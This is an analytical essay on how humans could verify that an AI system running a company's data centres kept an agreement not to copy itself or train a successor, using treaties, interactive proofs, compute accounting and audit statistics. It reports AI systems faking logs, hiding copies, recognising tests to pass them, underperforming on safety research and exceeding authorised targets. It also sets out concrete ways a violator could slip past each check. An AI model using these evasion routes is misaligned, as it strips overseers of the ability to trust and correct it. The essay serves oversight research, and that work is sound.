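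Much of this is conjecture. The essay gives no example of an AI system verifying another's honesty by reading its mind, only the suggestion that such systems might be able to. The essay is also about minds far beyond human ability, while the system in the data centres only has to be more capable than the company's staff. The argument gets stronger as the gap in ability grows, but the essay offers no way to tell when the gap is too large.

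### Why they propose a treaty among humans instead

Humans may be able to check whether other humans are building a superintelligent mind, even if they cannot check the mind itself. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. They argue that states can verify the agreement because frontier AI development needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Inspectors would find existing chips, track new ones and monitor how owners use them.

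The agreement would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is low; DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, used about four times as much computing. People could still use existing models, but developers could not train others on that scale.

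*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, gives a version in legal language that divides the burden between the states and those who suspect them. If inspectors cannot be sure enough what a group of chips is doing, the state has to turn the chips off. Anyone who trains a model above the limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. But if a state reports a training run between the two limits and the treaty's agency does not respond within 30 days, the state may go ahead.

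The draft also has its own series of escalating responses. A state must answer a concern within five days. Inspectors can demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours if a majority of the treaty's council approves, up to 20 times a year in any one country. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, a state could sabotage or bomb another's AI hardware on "credible evidence" that it was developing superintelligence or was about to. The attacker would judge that evidence first, and the council would review the decision afterwards. Iraq shows how dangerous that could be, since the United States and Britain also believed they had credible evidence.

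A treaty of this kind avoids the need for an agreement with a superintelligence only if it works before anyone builds a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but warned that advances in AI could weaken it. They also acknowledged that the political will did not exist and that the halt would deprive people of the benefits of more capable AI. The treaty would not help a company if a system it could not check already controlled its data centres.

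### The reply that checking can be easier than designing

People who are more hopeful about agreements with AI can reply that it is often easier to check an answer than to find one. It takes a while to find by hand two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051. But anyone who is told that 83 and 97 work can check this in a minute, without knowing how the answer was found or whether the person who gave it is honest. Computer scientists have proved much stronger results of this kind for precisely defined problems.

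The humans would therefore not need to know how to design a trustworthy mind. They could ask the AI system for a proof that a simple program can check, and refuse anything that comes without one. The Airlock already does this for an AI agent's individual actions.

It would also be enough for humans to accept a few honest designs and reject all the dishonest ones. They might reject most of the honest designs too, but these false alarms would do little harm if the system could try again. The essay's claim that humans could not tell good proposals from bad ones may therefore assume a stricter test than necessary.

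This reply is convincing only if the humans can state exactly what they want proved. They could state a limit on how much data leaves through a particular cable. But for the auditor, they would want proof that a new mind will report honestly for years, in unforeseen situations, and nobody knows how to turn that into a statement a simple program could check.

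## Whether a weaker mind can check a stronger mind's proof

It is easy to check that two numbers multiply to a third, but the AI system in the data centres would mostly need to prove negative claims, such as that it made no copy of itself and trained no successor. Such claims are harder to prove, just as a photograph can prove that two people have met but not that they never have.

In the 1980s, computer scientists found that a weak verifier can check some negative claims even when the prover is far more powerful and may be lying. Their method works if the claim is exact and the prover cannot predict the verifier's questions. A claim to have kept an agreement is rarely that exact, and it usually concerns events the verifier did not see.

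### How a weak verifier can catch a powerful liar

*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) described **interactive proofs**. In these, the verifier "must actively ask questions" instead of only reading a text, as with an ordinary proof, and accepts a very small chance of being fooled.

Carlson (2021), in *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs*, borrows an example from a textbook. A prover tells a colour-blind verifier that one of two wallets is red and the other green. They look the same to her. She puts them behind her back, swaps them or doesn't, and asks him which is which. He is right every time if he can see a difference, but only about half the time if there is no difference and he has to guess.

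The same idea works for a problem in mathematics. A graph is a set of dots, some of them joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the dots of one turns it into the other. Suppose one graph has six dots joined in a single ring, and another has six dots joined in two separate triangles. Both have six lines, with two at every dot, but they are not isomorphic.

A verifier could confirm this by trying all 720 ways to rename six dots. With 30 dots there are more than 10³² ways, and although much faster methods exist, nobody has found one that is guaranteed to be quick for every pair of large graphs. The prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by supplying the right renaming, but no such renaming exists if they aren't. According to MIT lecture notes, nobody knows whether every non-isomorphic pair has a short written proof that the two graphs differ in this way.

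Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, solved this with questions. Each round has four steps:

1. The verifier secretly flips a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. The verifier renames its dots at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which graph the verifier started from.
4. The verifier checks the answer against the coin.

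If the graphs are not isomorphic, a powerful prover can compare the shuffled graph with both originals and always answer correctly. If they are isomorphic, shuffling either one is equally likely to produce any given result, so the shuffled graph contains no information about the coin and even the most powerful prover can only guess.

A prover making a false claim therefore passes each round with probability 1/2, and all of 20 independent rounds with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

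To see how strong this evidence is, suppose the inspectors' 20% doubt about the data centres were a doubt about a claim of this kind. An honest prover would always pass, so after *k* correct answers the chance that the claim was false would be

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 2ᵏ).

Five rounds would reduce the chance to about 0.8%, below the strict 1% threshold, and twenty would reduce it to about one in four million.

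*Arthur-Merlin Proofs* (Bun, 2023) gives the general definition. The verifier can use random numbers but has limited time. Some prover must be able to make the verifier accept a true claim with probability at least 2/3, and no prover may be able to make it accept a false claim with probability above 1/3. The first condition limits false alarms, and the second limits missed violations. The verifier can make both errors arbitrarily rare by repeating the exchange and taking the majority result.

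The second condition covers every possible prover, so the verifier doesn't need to estimate how capable the prover is. This is the best reason to think that a more capable AI system won't necessarily defeat its inspectors.

Interactive proofs work for much more than graphs. Adi Shamir, building on work by others, showed that they cover any problem a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take far too long. For example, a prover might claim to know how many solutions a huge set of constraints has. Carlson describes how the verifier asks about simpler and simpler versions of the problem until it can solve one itself. The verifier's random choices make it very likely that a prover who lied about the first number has to lie about every later one, including the last, which the verifier can check.

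### What the verifier has to keep from the prover

If the prover could see the coin in the graph protocol, it could answer correctly every time, even if the graphs were isomorphic. *Computational Complexity*, a set of EPFL lecture notes, describes the protocol as seeming to depend crucially on the verifier's private coins.

Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved in 1986 that any interactive proof can be redesigned so that the verifier tosses its coins in the open. The prover sees each toss, but only after it has committed to its earlier answers. The prover must not be able to predict the questions, so the company's inspectors should not draw their random numbers on a computer that the AI system manages; dice would be safer.

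The prover can also keep secrets. In the graph protocol, a verifier who follows the rules already knows the right answer in every round, so they learn nothing except that the graphs are different. Computer scientists call this a **zero-knowledge proof**. Goldreich and colleagues showed that, if secure encryption exists, a prover can do the same for any claim that has a short, checkable proof, convincing the verifier that it has such a proof without revealing what the proof contains.

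An AI system might be able to prove something about its stored records without showing them to anybody. This could help with the problem Coe and Vaynman found in arms control, where a state may refuse inspections because they would reveal its weaknesses.

### Why it is harder to prove that you kept a promise

In the graph protocol, the claim is only about two graphs, which both parties have in front of them. An AI system's claim that it made no copies is about every machine it could have reached in the past year. The inspectors do not have those machines in front of them and may not know which ones they are.

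An interactive proof could still help with part of the evidence. Suppose the AI system claims that none of the ten million jobs in a log sent data to an unapproved address. This claim is exact, since it puts the number of such jobs at zero, and the system could prove it to inspectors who don't have time to examine every job. Carlson describes a related method in which the prover rewrites a proof so that the verifier needs to read only a fixed number of its bits, however long the proof is. But the proof about the log would cover only the jobs in it, not the nine missing days, and would not show that the system had logged every job.

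A more basic difficulty is that keeping a promise not to copy itself gives an AI system no special ability. A prover passes the graph test by doing something it could not reliably do if its claim were false, but a system that has made copies can do everything it could have done without them. It can answer any question that an honest system can, so it is hard to see what inspectors could ask to tell the two apart.

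Some promises are easier to check because breaking them uses up a limited resource. For example, if the chips in the data centres spent every hour on approved jobs, they had no time left to train a successor. A compliant system could show how it used all the hours, while a violator would be unable to explain some of them.

### Carlson's proposal for AI safety

Carlson proposes using interactive proofs to check artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Humans would question the first generation, and each generation would then question its more capable successor. Carlson lists four requirements: a property to prove, such as having the right values; a proof method that suits the property; a way to represent the property so that the method applies; and a suitable source of random numbers.

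The third requirement is the difficult one. In one of Carlson's examples, a diagram assigns a prime number to each step a robot can take when deciding what to do. The number for a behaviour is the product of the primes for its steps. One sequence that ends in a test of whether a task is ethical has the number 2 × 3 × 3 × 31 = 558. The prime for the ethical test is 31, so anyone can confirm that the sequence includes that test by checking that 558 is divisible by 31.

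This shows that the robot ran a step called an ethical test, but not that the test was any good. Carlson acknowledges that, in general, nobody can currently describe ethical rules precisely enough, and that without a precise description of safety, the method might reduce risk without proving a system safe.

The example also assumes that the AI system makes decisions by following a diagram that humans can read and number. Nobody has a comparable diagram for the weights of current AI models. Carlson does say the method applies only if designers restrict the systems that control the AI's behaviour to provably reliable types.

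Another proposal would check whether an AI system has altered its own rules. Humans would store an approved copy of the rules where the system could not change it. The verifier would turn the approved copy and the system's current copy into polynomials and evaluate both at the same random numbers. If the rules differed, the results would almost certainly differ too. The check tests an exact claim, that two files contain the same rules, and it works for some simple kinds of program. But a system could cheat by submitting a copy of the old rules while running on new ones. The company would need some other way to know which copy was controlling the data centres.

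Carlson also suggests questioning several AI systems that cannot communicate with one another and looking for inconsistencies. This lets a verifier check more, even if the provers agree on a strategy beforehand, as long as they can't communicate during the questioning. A company could do this by isolating several instances of its AI system, but they would have to be on machines and networks that the system did not run.

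Carlson calls these methods "necessary but not sufficient" for human safety. "Necessary" seems too strong, since humans might protect themselves in other ways, such as by physically limiting what a system can do. The proposal identifies what someone would have to supply before the mathematics could help, but it doesn't give a usable definition of compliance for an agreement like the one over the data centres.

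### What a fixed checker cannot prove

Even an exact claim may be impossible to prove. Hasan (2026) argues in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* that any fixed formal checker will fail to certify some compliant behaviour, however much computing power it has.

The argument uses **Kolmogorov complexity**, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a string of data. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them. A million random coin flips almost certainly have high complexity because a program usually has to list them all to print them.

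Hasan encodes each case as a string that contains the situation, what the AI system did and the policy it had to follow. The string's complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Suppose a checker never proves anything false and can prove statements of the form "this case complies with the policy, and its complexity is above *n*". A program could go through every possible proof in order, stop at the first one that establishes such a statement, and print the case it describes. Only the number *n* in this program changes. If the rest takes 10,000 bits and *n* is one million, the whole program is only slightly longer than 10,000 bits, but it prints a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print. Because this is a contradiction, the checker cannot prove any such statement for large enough *n*.

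Hasan concludes that no fixed checker can certify every compliant case above a given complexity, but this doesn't follow from the theorem. The theorem implies only that the checker can't prove both that a case complies and that its complexity is above that level. The checker may still be able to prove that the case complies.

For example, suppose the policy forbids outgoing transfers larger than one gigabyte. A simple program can count the bytes in any transfer and certify every one that complies, including transfers of random data with very high complexity. The program cannot prove that the data is that complex, but it doesn't need to do so to check the size.

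Alan Turing's work in the 1930s limits what a checker can prove about some policies. It implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program will ever do some particular thing, such as send out a certain file. A checker that never makes a false claim must therefore fail to certify some programs that would never send the file. This limit applies to programs that can run forever with unlimited memory. If every job in the data centres has to stop within an hour, a checker could in principle settle the question by following everything the job does, although this might take too long.

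If the checker refuses whatever it cannot prove, such limits lead to false alarms rather than missed violations. The AI system could then rewrite a rejected job in a simpler form and submit it again. Carlson welcomes limits on what a formal system can express, calling them "a critically necessary feature, not a bug", because they can keep an AI system's behaviour within safe bounds. However, some useful jobs might never get approval.

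Hasan recommends asking for a proof with each action instead of trying to build a checker that recognises every acceptable action. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because a proof that an action complies need not establish the action's complexity. The recommendation is sensible, although the theorem supports it less than Hasan claims. The AI system designed the action and may know why it is safe, so it should often be able to supply the proof more easily than humans could find it.

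### What a certificate for an action covers

Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, sets out one way to supply such proofs. As with the Airlock that Ciliberto and colleagues designed, an AI agent would have to attach a proof to a proposed action. Here the proof is a short certificate that could keep the underlying data private, and checking it would not require access to the agent's internal workings.

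The method turns a policy into arithmetic in which zero means "true" and any positive number means "false". It expresses equality between two numbers as the square of their difference, which is zero only if they are equal. It adds the values of two conditions to require both, and multiplies them to require at least one. It expresses a limit as a value that is 0 when the number is within the limit and 1 when it isn't.

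Suppose the company lets the AI system send data only to address 3 or address 7, and never more than 50 gigabytes at a time. A transfer of 40 gigabytes to address 7 gives

(7 − 3)² × (7 − 7)² + 0 = 0,

so it complies. The same transfer to address 5 gives

(5 − 3)² × (5 − 7)² + 0 = 16,

so it doesn't. A cryptographic proof can then show that the result is zero without making the verifier repeat the calculation.

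For some claims, the certificate must also include the steps that lead to the answer. In one of Gabbay's examples, a table correctly states that 2² = 4 but leaves out 2¹ = 2, an earlier step that the proof depends on. The check rejects the table even though everything in it is true. Iraq's denial failed for a similar reason, but an AI agent could quickly add the missing step and try again.

Gabbay says that a certificate proves only that one action meets one formal rule. It does not prove that the rule was the right one, or that the software turned it into arithmetic correctly. Like an Airlock proof, it also does not cover anything the agent does through another channel.

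The graph protocol is also secure against a prover with unlimited ability, whereas short cryptographic proofs are usually secure only if the prover cannot solve certain very hard mathematical problems. That assumption is reasonable for a travel-booking agent, but less so for an AI system that might be better at mathematics than anyone who designed the proof.

The certificates are also a proposal for now. Gabbay still has to turn the mathematics into an efficient working system, and Gabbay's list of remaining problems includes auditing the rules and testing the software that translates them.

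Much of what humans want from an AI system can't be written as a formula. If the company wants to know whether a repair was necessary, the system can only give reasons and evidence, and the inspectors have to judge them. No theorem limits how often a persuasive but false explanation will fool the inspectors. Asking for twenty explanations doesn't reduce the risk to one in a million, because a system that can invent one persuasive false explanation can probably invent more.

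### Accounting for every hour of computing

**Compute accounting**, a method from Baker and colleagues, can prove one kind of negative claim about the physical world. A verifier could check whether permitted work explains all the large-scale computing that a state or company did. Similarly, a financial auditor can't look for every possible theft, but can check that all the money that came in went to a known purpose.

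To show that nobody did forbidden work, the verifier has to confirm four claims:

- The declared work is what the chips actually did.
- The declared work follows the rules.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- There are no large data centres or collections of chips that nobody declared.

If all four are true, no forbidden large-scale work took place. A promise to do something can be much easier to check than a promise not to do something. A company that promises to run a particular AI model for a customer has to prove only the first claim, because it doesn't matter what else the company did.

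A negative promise is only as well protected as the weakest of the four checks. Suppose the verifier has a 95% chance of detecting cheating on each of the first three claims but only a 40% chance of finding a hidden data centre. A sensible cheat would build a hidden data centre, so the chance of detection is about 40%.

For the first claim, the verifier could choose parts of the declared work at random and repeat them on chips it trusts. If 5% of the declared work was fake, a random sample of 100 parts would have less than a 1% chance of missing all of it. As in the graph protocol, the prover must not know in advance what the verifier will check. The verifier must also be able to reproduce honest results exactly or almost exactly. That can be difficult because computers may round numbers differently each time, but Baker and colleagues think ordinary engineering can solve this for running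 a finished model.

For the third claim, the verifier needs to know how much computing the chips did in total. One of the methods that Baker and colleagues describe counts the hours for which the chips were active and compares them with the hours that the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × efficiency).

Efficiency is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves. Suppose the company's data centres have 10,000 chips, which ran for 30 days, for a total of 7.2 million chip-hours. Each chip can do at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, and the AI system declares jobs that needed 10²⁵ operations in total.

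| Efficiency the inspectors assume | Chip-hours explained | Chip-hours unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6.94 million | 0.26 million |
| 50% | 5.56 million | 1.64 million |
| 60% | 4.63 million | 2.57 million |

At 50% efficiency, the unexplained hours would be enough for about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the limit for a training run in the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. At 40%, almost all the hours are explained. The inspectors' conclusion therefore depends heavily on their estimate of efficiency, which Baker and colleagues report can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the work, the chips and the software.

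To be safe, Baker and colleagues want the verifier to assume that jobs run at high efficiency. An honest operator that runs its jobs slowly could then appear to be hiding something. If a more capable AI system could run the approved jobs faster than any human engineer thought possible, it would have spare hours that did not show up in the accounts. Baker and colleagues also suggest measuring how the chips' power use changes over time, since an unexpectedly fast method might have an unexpected pattern.

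A prover could also pad its declared work with calculations it never ran, or claim to have run the same job more often than it did. The paper proposes a defence against each of these tricks, but acknowledges that its methods for checking declared work cannot rule out new attacks. This is a serious weakness when the prover is more capable than the people who designed the checks, because they can only test the attacks they know about. The proof for the graph protocol also covers attacks that nobody has thought of.

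The equipment can fail too. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop in 2020 to break an Intel hardware security feature that had a high security certification. They also report that in 2024 people found 55 vulnerabilities in the security features that Intel and AMD use to protect private computing. An AI system better at hacking than that student would be a harder test for any meter or chip.

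### What the accounts would miss

Compute accounting is meant to detect work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Smaller amounts can fall within the margin of error. If the inspectors could explain 96% of the computing in the company's data centres, the remaining 4% would equal 400 chips running continuously. At 40% efficiency, those chips could do 10²⁴ operations in about 72 days. The AI system could therefore train a fairly capable successor without the inspectors reliably detecting it from the accounts.

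An unused copy of the system would not show up in the accounts. Even a running copy might need only a few chips, which could belong to someone who didn't know what the chips were running. The company could audit its own buildings perfectly and still miss the copy. To confirm that there were no undeclared chips elsewhere, it would need governments to track chips from the factory onwards, as Baker and colleagues propose.

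They suggest two of their methods might help with small-scale use. Security features inside the chips could keep a model's weights encrypted so that only other monitored chips could run it, and network taps could record what moved between machines. If this worked, a stolen copy would be useless on an ordinary computer. But they expect states could get around these methods until researchers make much more progress on securing them.

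Baker and colleagues wrote about governments and developers. Some of their proposals would also work for an agreement with an AI system, because a power meter measures the same thing whoever schedules the jobs. But if the AI system schedules the jobs, maintains the meters and writes the accounts, the company needs other people to install and guard the meters, and a way to read them that does not go through the AI system.

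## How much a clean record shows when a violator could produce the same one

Even if the company's meters work and nobody tampers with them, the inspectors must decide how much a clean record should reassure them. That depends on how often a system that had broken the agreement would produce the same record.

### What one passed audit is worth

The **likelihood ratio** is the probability that a compliant system would produce the evidence, divided by the probability that a violator would. Suppose compliant systems pass a certain audit 95% of the time and violators pass 40%. The likelihood ratio of a pass is then 95/40, or about 2.4. If violators passed as often as compliant systems, the ratio would be 1, and a pass would be no evidence of compliance, however thorough the audit looked.

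The inspectors can update their estimate by multiplying:

odds of compliance after the audit = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Suppose the chance of a violation is 20% before any audit, so the odds that the system complied are 4 to 1. Passing one audit raises those odds to 9.5 to 1, which lowers the chance of a violation to about 9.5%. Suppose also that the agreement requires a chance below 1%, which is the right threshold if a missed violation is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Four passes bring the chance down to about 0.8% if the audits are independent, so that a violator that passes one is no more likely to pass the next.

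A compliant system passes all four about 81% of the time. If it fails one, the estimated chance of a violation rises sharply, because violators fail 12 times as often as compliant systems do. A failure at the start would raise that chance from 20% to 75%. A compliant system could still recover, but it would need seven passes in a row to bring the chance below 1%.

If violators have learned to pass 94% of audits, and compliant systems pass 95% and fail the rest by chance, one pass lowers the chance of a violation from 20% to only 19.8%. Getting below 1% would take about 304 passes in a row, which a compliant system would achieve about once in six million attempts.

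The company could count failures instead of requiring a perfect run. But an honest system would then need roughly 3,400 independent audits on average, or more than nine years at one a day. If violators passed exactly as often as compliant systems, no number of audits would be enough. Violators can therefore put the standard out of an honest system's reach by imitating it better, even though the honest system's own behavior stays the same.

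### Why ten passes may be worth no more than one

Repeated audits of a single AI system are rarely independent of one another, because the same system answers the questions each time, with the same knowledge and records. If it forged logs that fooled the inspectors once, those logs will probably fool them again.

In an extreme case, 40% of violators have a deception that always works and the rest always fail, so violators still pass the first audit 40% of the time.

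| Passes in a row | Chance of a violation if audits are independent | Chance if the same deception works every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 4.2% | 10.0% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| 10 | 0.004% | 14.3% |

Passing the first check rules out every violator without a working deception. Passing later checks rules out no more violators, and it slowly raises the chance that the system is a violator, because honest systems sometimes fail by accident and the remaining violators never do.

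*Overwhelming evidence?* (2016), a news article about a mathematical study of this effect, gives the example of witnesses who all identify the same suspect. Their agreement would be unsurprising if the suspect had held them hostage for a month, but suspicious if they had only glimpsed a stranger. *Too good to be true*, a post on a statistics blog, objects that the study's conclusion seems to depend on an assumption about independence and that the study has no data on real police line-ups. A similar objection applies to the table, since the rise from 9.5% to 14.3% disappears if honest systems never fail by accident. Even then, the chance of a violation doesn't fall after the first pass. With the inspectors' starting estimate of 20%, repeating the test can never bring that chance below 1% if more than about 4% of violators can pass every time.

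Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The resulting model cheated on graded tasks but did no worse than the ordinary model on safety tests unrelated to hacking or grading. For instance, it refused to help with a terrorist plot, but it stopped refusing such requests when the researchers made clear that a grader would score the answer. The usual safety tests had a likelihood ratio of about 1 for telling this model from the ordinary one, so repeating them would not have helped.

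The experiment also suggests how to estimate a figure like 40%. The company could train a system to break rules on purpose and count how often it passes the audit. That would be much better than guessing, although a violator more capable than any the company can safely build might pass more often.

### Whether AI models can tell a test from real use

A violator could pass nearly every audit if it recognised audits and behaved well only during them. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test **evaluation awareness**, and several groups have measured it since 2025.

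In one early study, researchers gave nine models 1,000 transcripts of AI conversations and tasks and asked which came from tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts in which an AI used tools, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. Two human reviewers scored 0.996 on the transcripts with tool use. The models also labeled too many transcripts as tests.

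*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer material, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and the questions that worked best for each model. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. A score of 0.89 means that, given a random transcript of each kind, the model rates the one from a test as more test-like about 89% of the time. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

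These scores measure what a model can do when asked directly whether it is being tested. A model might never consider the question unprompted, and it might answer dishonestly, which Li and colleagues did not check. A model can also suspect a test without saying so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple statistical tool could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models by reading their internal activity, with a score above 0.7.

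The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is more mixed. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, described experiments in which removing a model's awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it, which is the pattern an inspector would fear. In November 2026 peralice, in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reported a similar effect on a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 34% of the time, but 7% when the instructions described the task as part of a benchmark. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. The results come from a single task, and the post calls them very tentative.

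OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite gap in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test with how the models behaved in roughly similar situations during real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being tested in 57–84% of the test runs and 5–24% of the real ones.

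The models' beliefs about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered most. They respected the warning 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they mistook the warning for one. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose changed the results substantially, in opposite directions.

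Honest systems can also have trouble proving that they comply. If a compliant system misreads the audit and passes only 50% of the time, while violators pass 40% of the time, the likelihood ratio for each pass falls to 1.25. The system would then need 15 passes in a row to bring the probability that it is a violator below 1%, and it would manage that in only about one of every 33,000 attempts.

### What test recognition does to a clean record

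Suppose a compliant system passes 95% of audits, and a violator passes 95% of the audits it recognises and 40% of those it doesn't.

| How often a violator recognises an audit | How often it passes | Passes in a row needed to get below 1% | Chance that a compliant system manages this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 40% | 4 | 81% |
| Half the time | 67.5% | 10 | 60% |
| 90% of the time | 89.5% | 54 | 6% |
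| Always | 95% | No number is enough | – |

The scores from *EvalDetectBench* don't translate directly into the first column, because nobody has shown that a model which can recognise a test will always notice and act on it. The table also assumes that the violator recognises each audit independently, which favours the inspectors. A clean record loses only some of its value as evidence when recognition is moderate, but nearly all of it when recognition is close to perfect. Newer models keep getting better at recognising tests.

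GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, has a clean record that is hard to interpret. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. A few days after the release, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) added that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

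In *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critic could not rule out that the model was faking good behaviour, but that is weak evidence that it was. The drop from 48% to 0% probably shows some real improvement, since the model's predecessor often failed the same test. How much improvement it shows depends on how often a model that would exceed its authority in real use would still score 0%, and nobody has measured that.

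A clean record is also weaker evidence of future compliance than of past compliance. An AI system that means to break the agreement only when it is sure to get away with it will have the same record as an honest system until then. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* warns that a model may act more cooperative in tests if it infers that it must appear safe to be released. An agreement that makes an AI system prove its compliance every year would create the same incentive.

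### Tests that resemble ordinary work

A pass is more informative when the audit is harder to recognise. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes an attempt to predict a new model's behaviour with simulations based on real conversations. Models suspected a test about as rarely in these simulations as in real use. The simulations predicted the new rate of misbehaviour better than the previous model's record did in 8 of 11 cases where the rate of a particular kind had changed by at least half between models.

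But a more capable model may detect flaws in a test that an earlier model missed. OpenAI warned that an environment can seem realistic to one generation of models and artificial to the next, Infobae reports. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI has already said that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Inspectors who keep improving their tests might keep up for a while, but they would have no obvious way to know when they had fallen behind.

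Evaluators can also compare tasks that should give the same result. OpenAI gave Astra matched programming tasks, describing some as safety research and others as work on AI capabilities. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden requirements in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version, according to thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI had no evidence that this was strategic, and the model may have been uneasy about the tasks. However, OpenAI's monitors had not flagged most of the sessions in which staff first noticed the problem. Each piece of work could pass for an ordinary poor effort, and the difference appeared only when the two versions were compared.

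The company could similarly compare how quickly its AI system installs network meters with how quickly it installs other equipment that is equally hard to install. To pass, a violator would have to work just as well on the meters that might expose it, which is partly what the company wants. A very capable violator could still keep the difference too small to measure. None of this helps much against a system that behaves perfectly at work and has already made one hidden copy.

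### Records fixed early and kept by others

Evidence is harder to fake if it exists before anyone knows what the dispute will be about. The AI system could send the company a digital fingerprint of its logs every hour, and an honest system would lose almost nothing by doing so. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and with a good method nobody knows how to find a different file that gives the same code. If the inspectors became suspicious in December about something in March, the system could not rewrite the March logs to suit its explanation without changing their fingerprint.

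A violator would have to write false logs in March and make them consistent with any evidence that might emerge later. Many violators would make mistakes, but one that had planned the violation could prepare its false account beforehand. The fingerprint shows only that the log has not changed, so a log that was false from the start will still match it. A system much better at mathematics than humans might also find a way to break the fingerprint method, in which case storing complete copies would be safer.

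The next step is to have others record the same events. The electricity supplier knows how much power the data centres used, and the network operator knows how much data left them. Suppose the chance of a violation is 20% before anyone checks three outside records. A violator has a 50% chance of corrupting any one of them without detection, and each record of a compliant system comes back clean 95% of the time. If the violator has to corrupt each record separately, it will succeed with all three only 12.5% of the time, and three clean records lower the chance of a violation to 3.5%. If one method works on all three, it will succeed 50% of the time, and three clean records lower the chance only to 12.7%. Whether the outsiders' equipment has different weaknesses therefore matters more than how many outsiders keep records, and a paper logbook at the power station may be more useful than another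 server running the same software.

Outside assessors can also examine records on site. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four organisations do this. One of them, Transluce, will have staff spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own safety tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Another, Apollo Research, may not publish findings based only on staff conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms them. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so, thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. This is useful because readers can learn of a refusal that would otherwise stay private.

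These assessors judge a developer, and they read many of its records on the developer's own systems. Reading records this way would be a serious weakness in the data centres, where the AI system could change what an assessor saw on screen.

### Disclosures that would cost a violator more

An AI system could also offer to do something that is worthwhile only for an honest system, such as letting the company erase every machine in the data centres and reinstall approved software. Suppose staying in charge of the data centres is worth 100 to the system. If the machines were erased, an honest system would lose work worth 5, but a violator would lose 150 because that would destroy the successor it secretly trained there. An honest system would therefore allow the erasure to stay in charge, while a violator would rather lose the data centres.

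A sacrifice can show good faith only if the burden falls mainly on violators. If the company demanded that the system give up half its computing power, an honest system and a violator would lose about the same amount, so agreeing would reveal little. A refusal can be ambiguous too, because an honest system might be trying to protect its weights.

Reporting a gap in the company's own monitoring, such as a network connection that nobody was watching, could be another disclosure that a violator has more reason to avoid than an honest system does. The violator would lose a way out, while the honest system would give up nothing it meant to use. But a more capable violator might know of ten such connections and report only nine. The inspectors would then have to judge whether the system would have found the tenth, and they may have little idea how many there are.

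A capable violator can also reduce its losses by moving its successor to a machine elsewhere before it offers to have the data centres erased. It then loses 5 from the erasure, the same as an honest system, so the offer is no longer evidence of honesty. The company would therefore have to restrict outgoing data before the system had a successor to move.

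## When a demand for proof that cannot be met leads to conflict

An AI system that has kept its agreement but expects to fail every inspection gains nothing from its honesty. If it will lose the data centres anyway, it may as well hide a copy of itself first. The system and any humans who understand this each have a reason to act before the other does. A burden of proof that nobody can meet can therefore lead to conflict, though conflict may not be inevitable.

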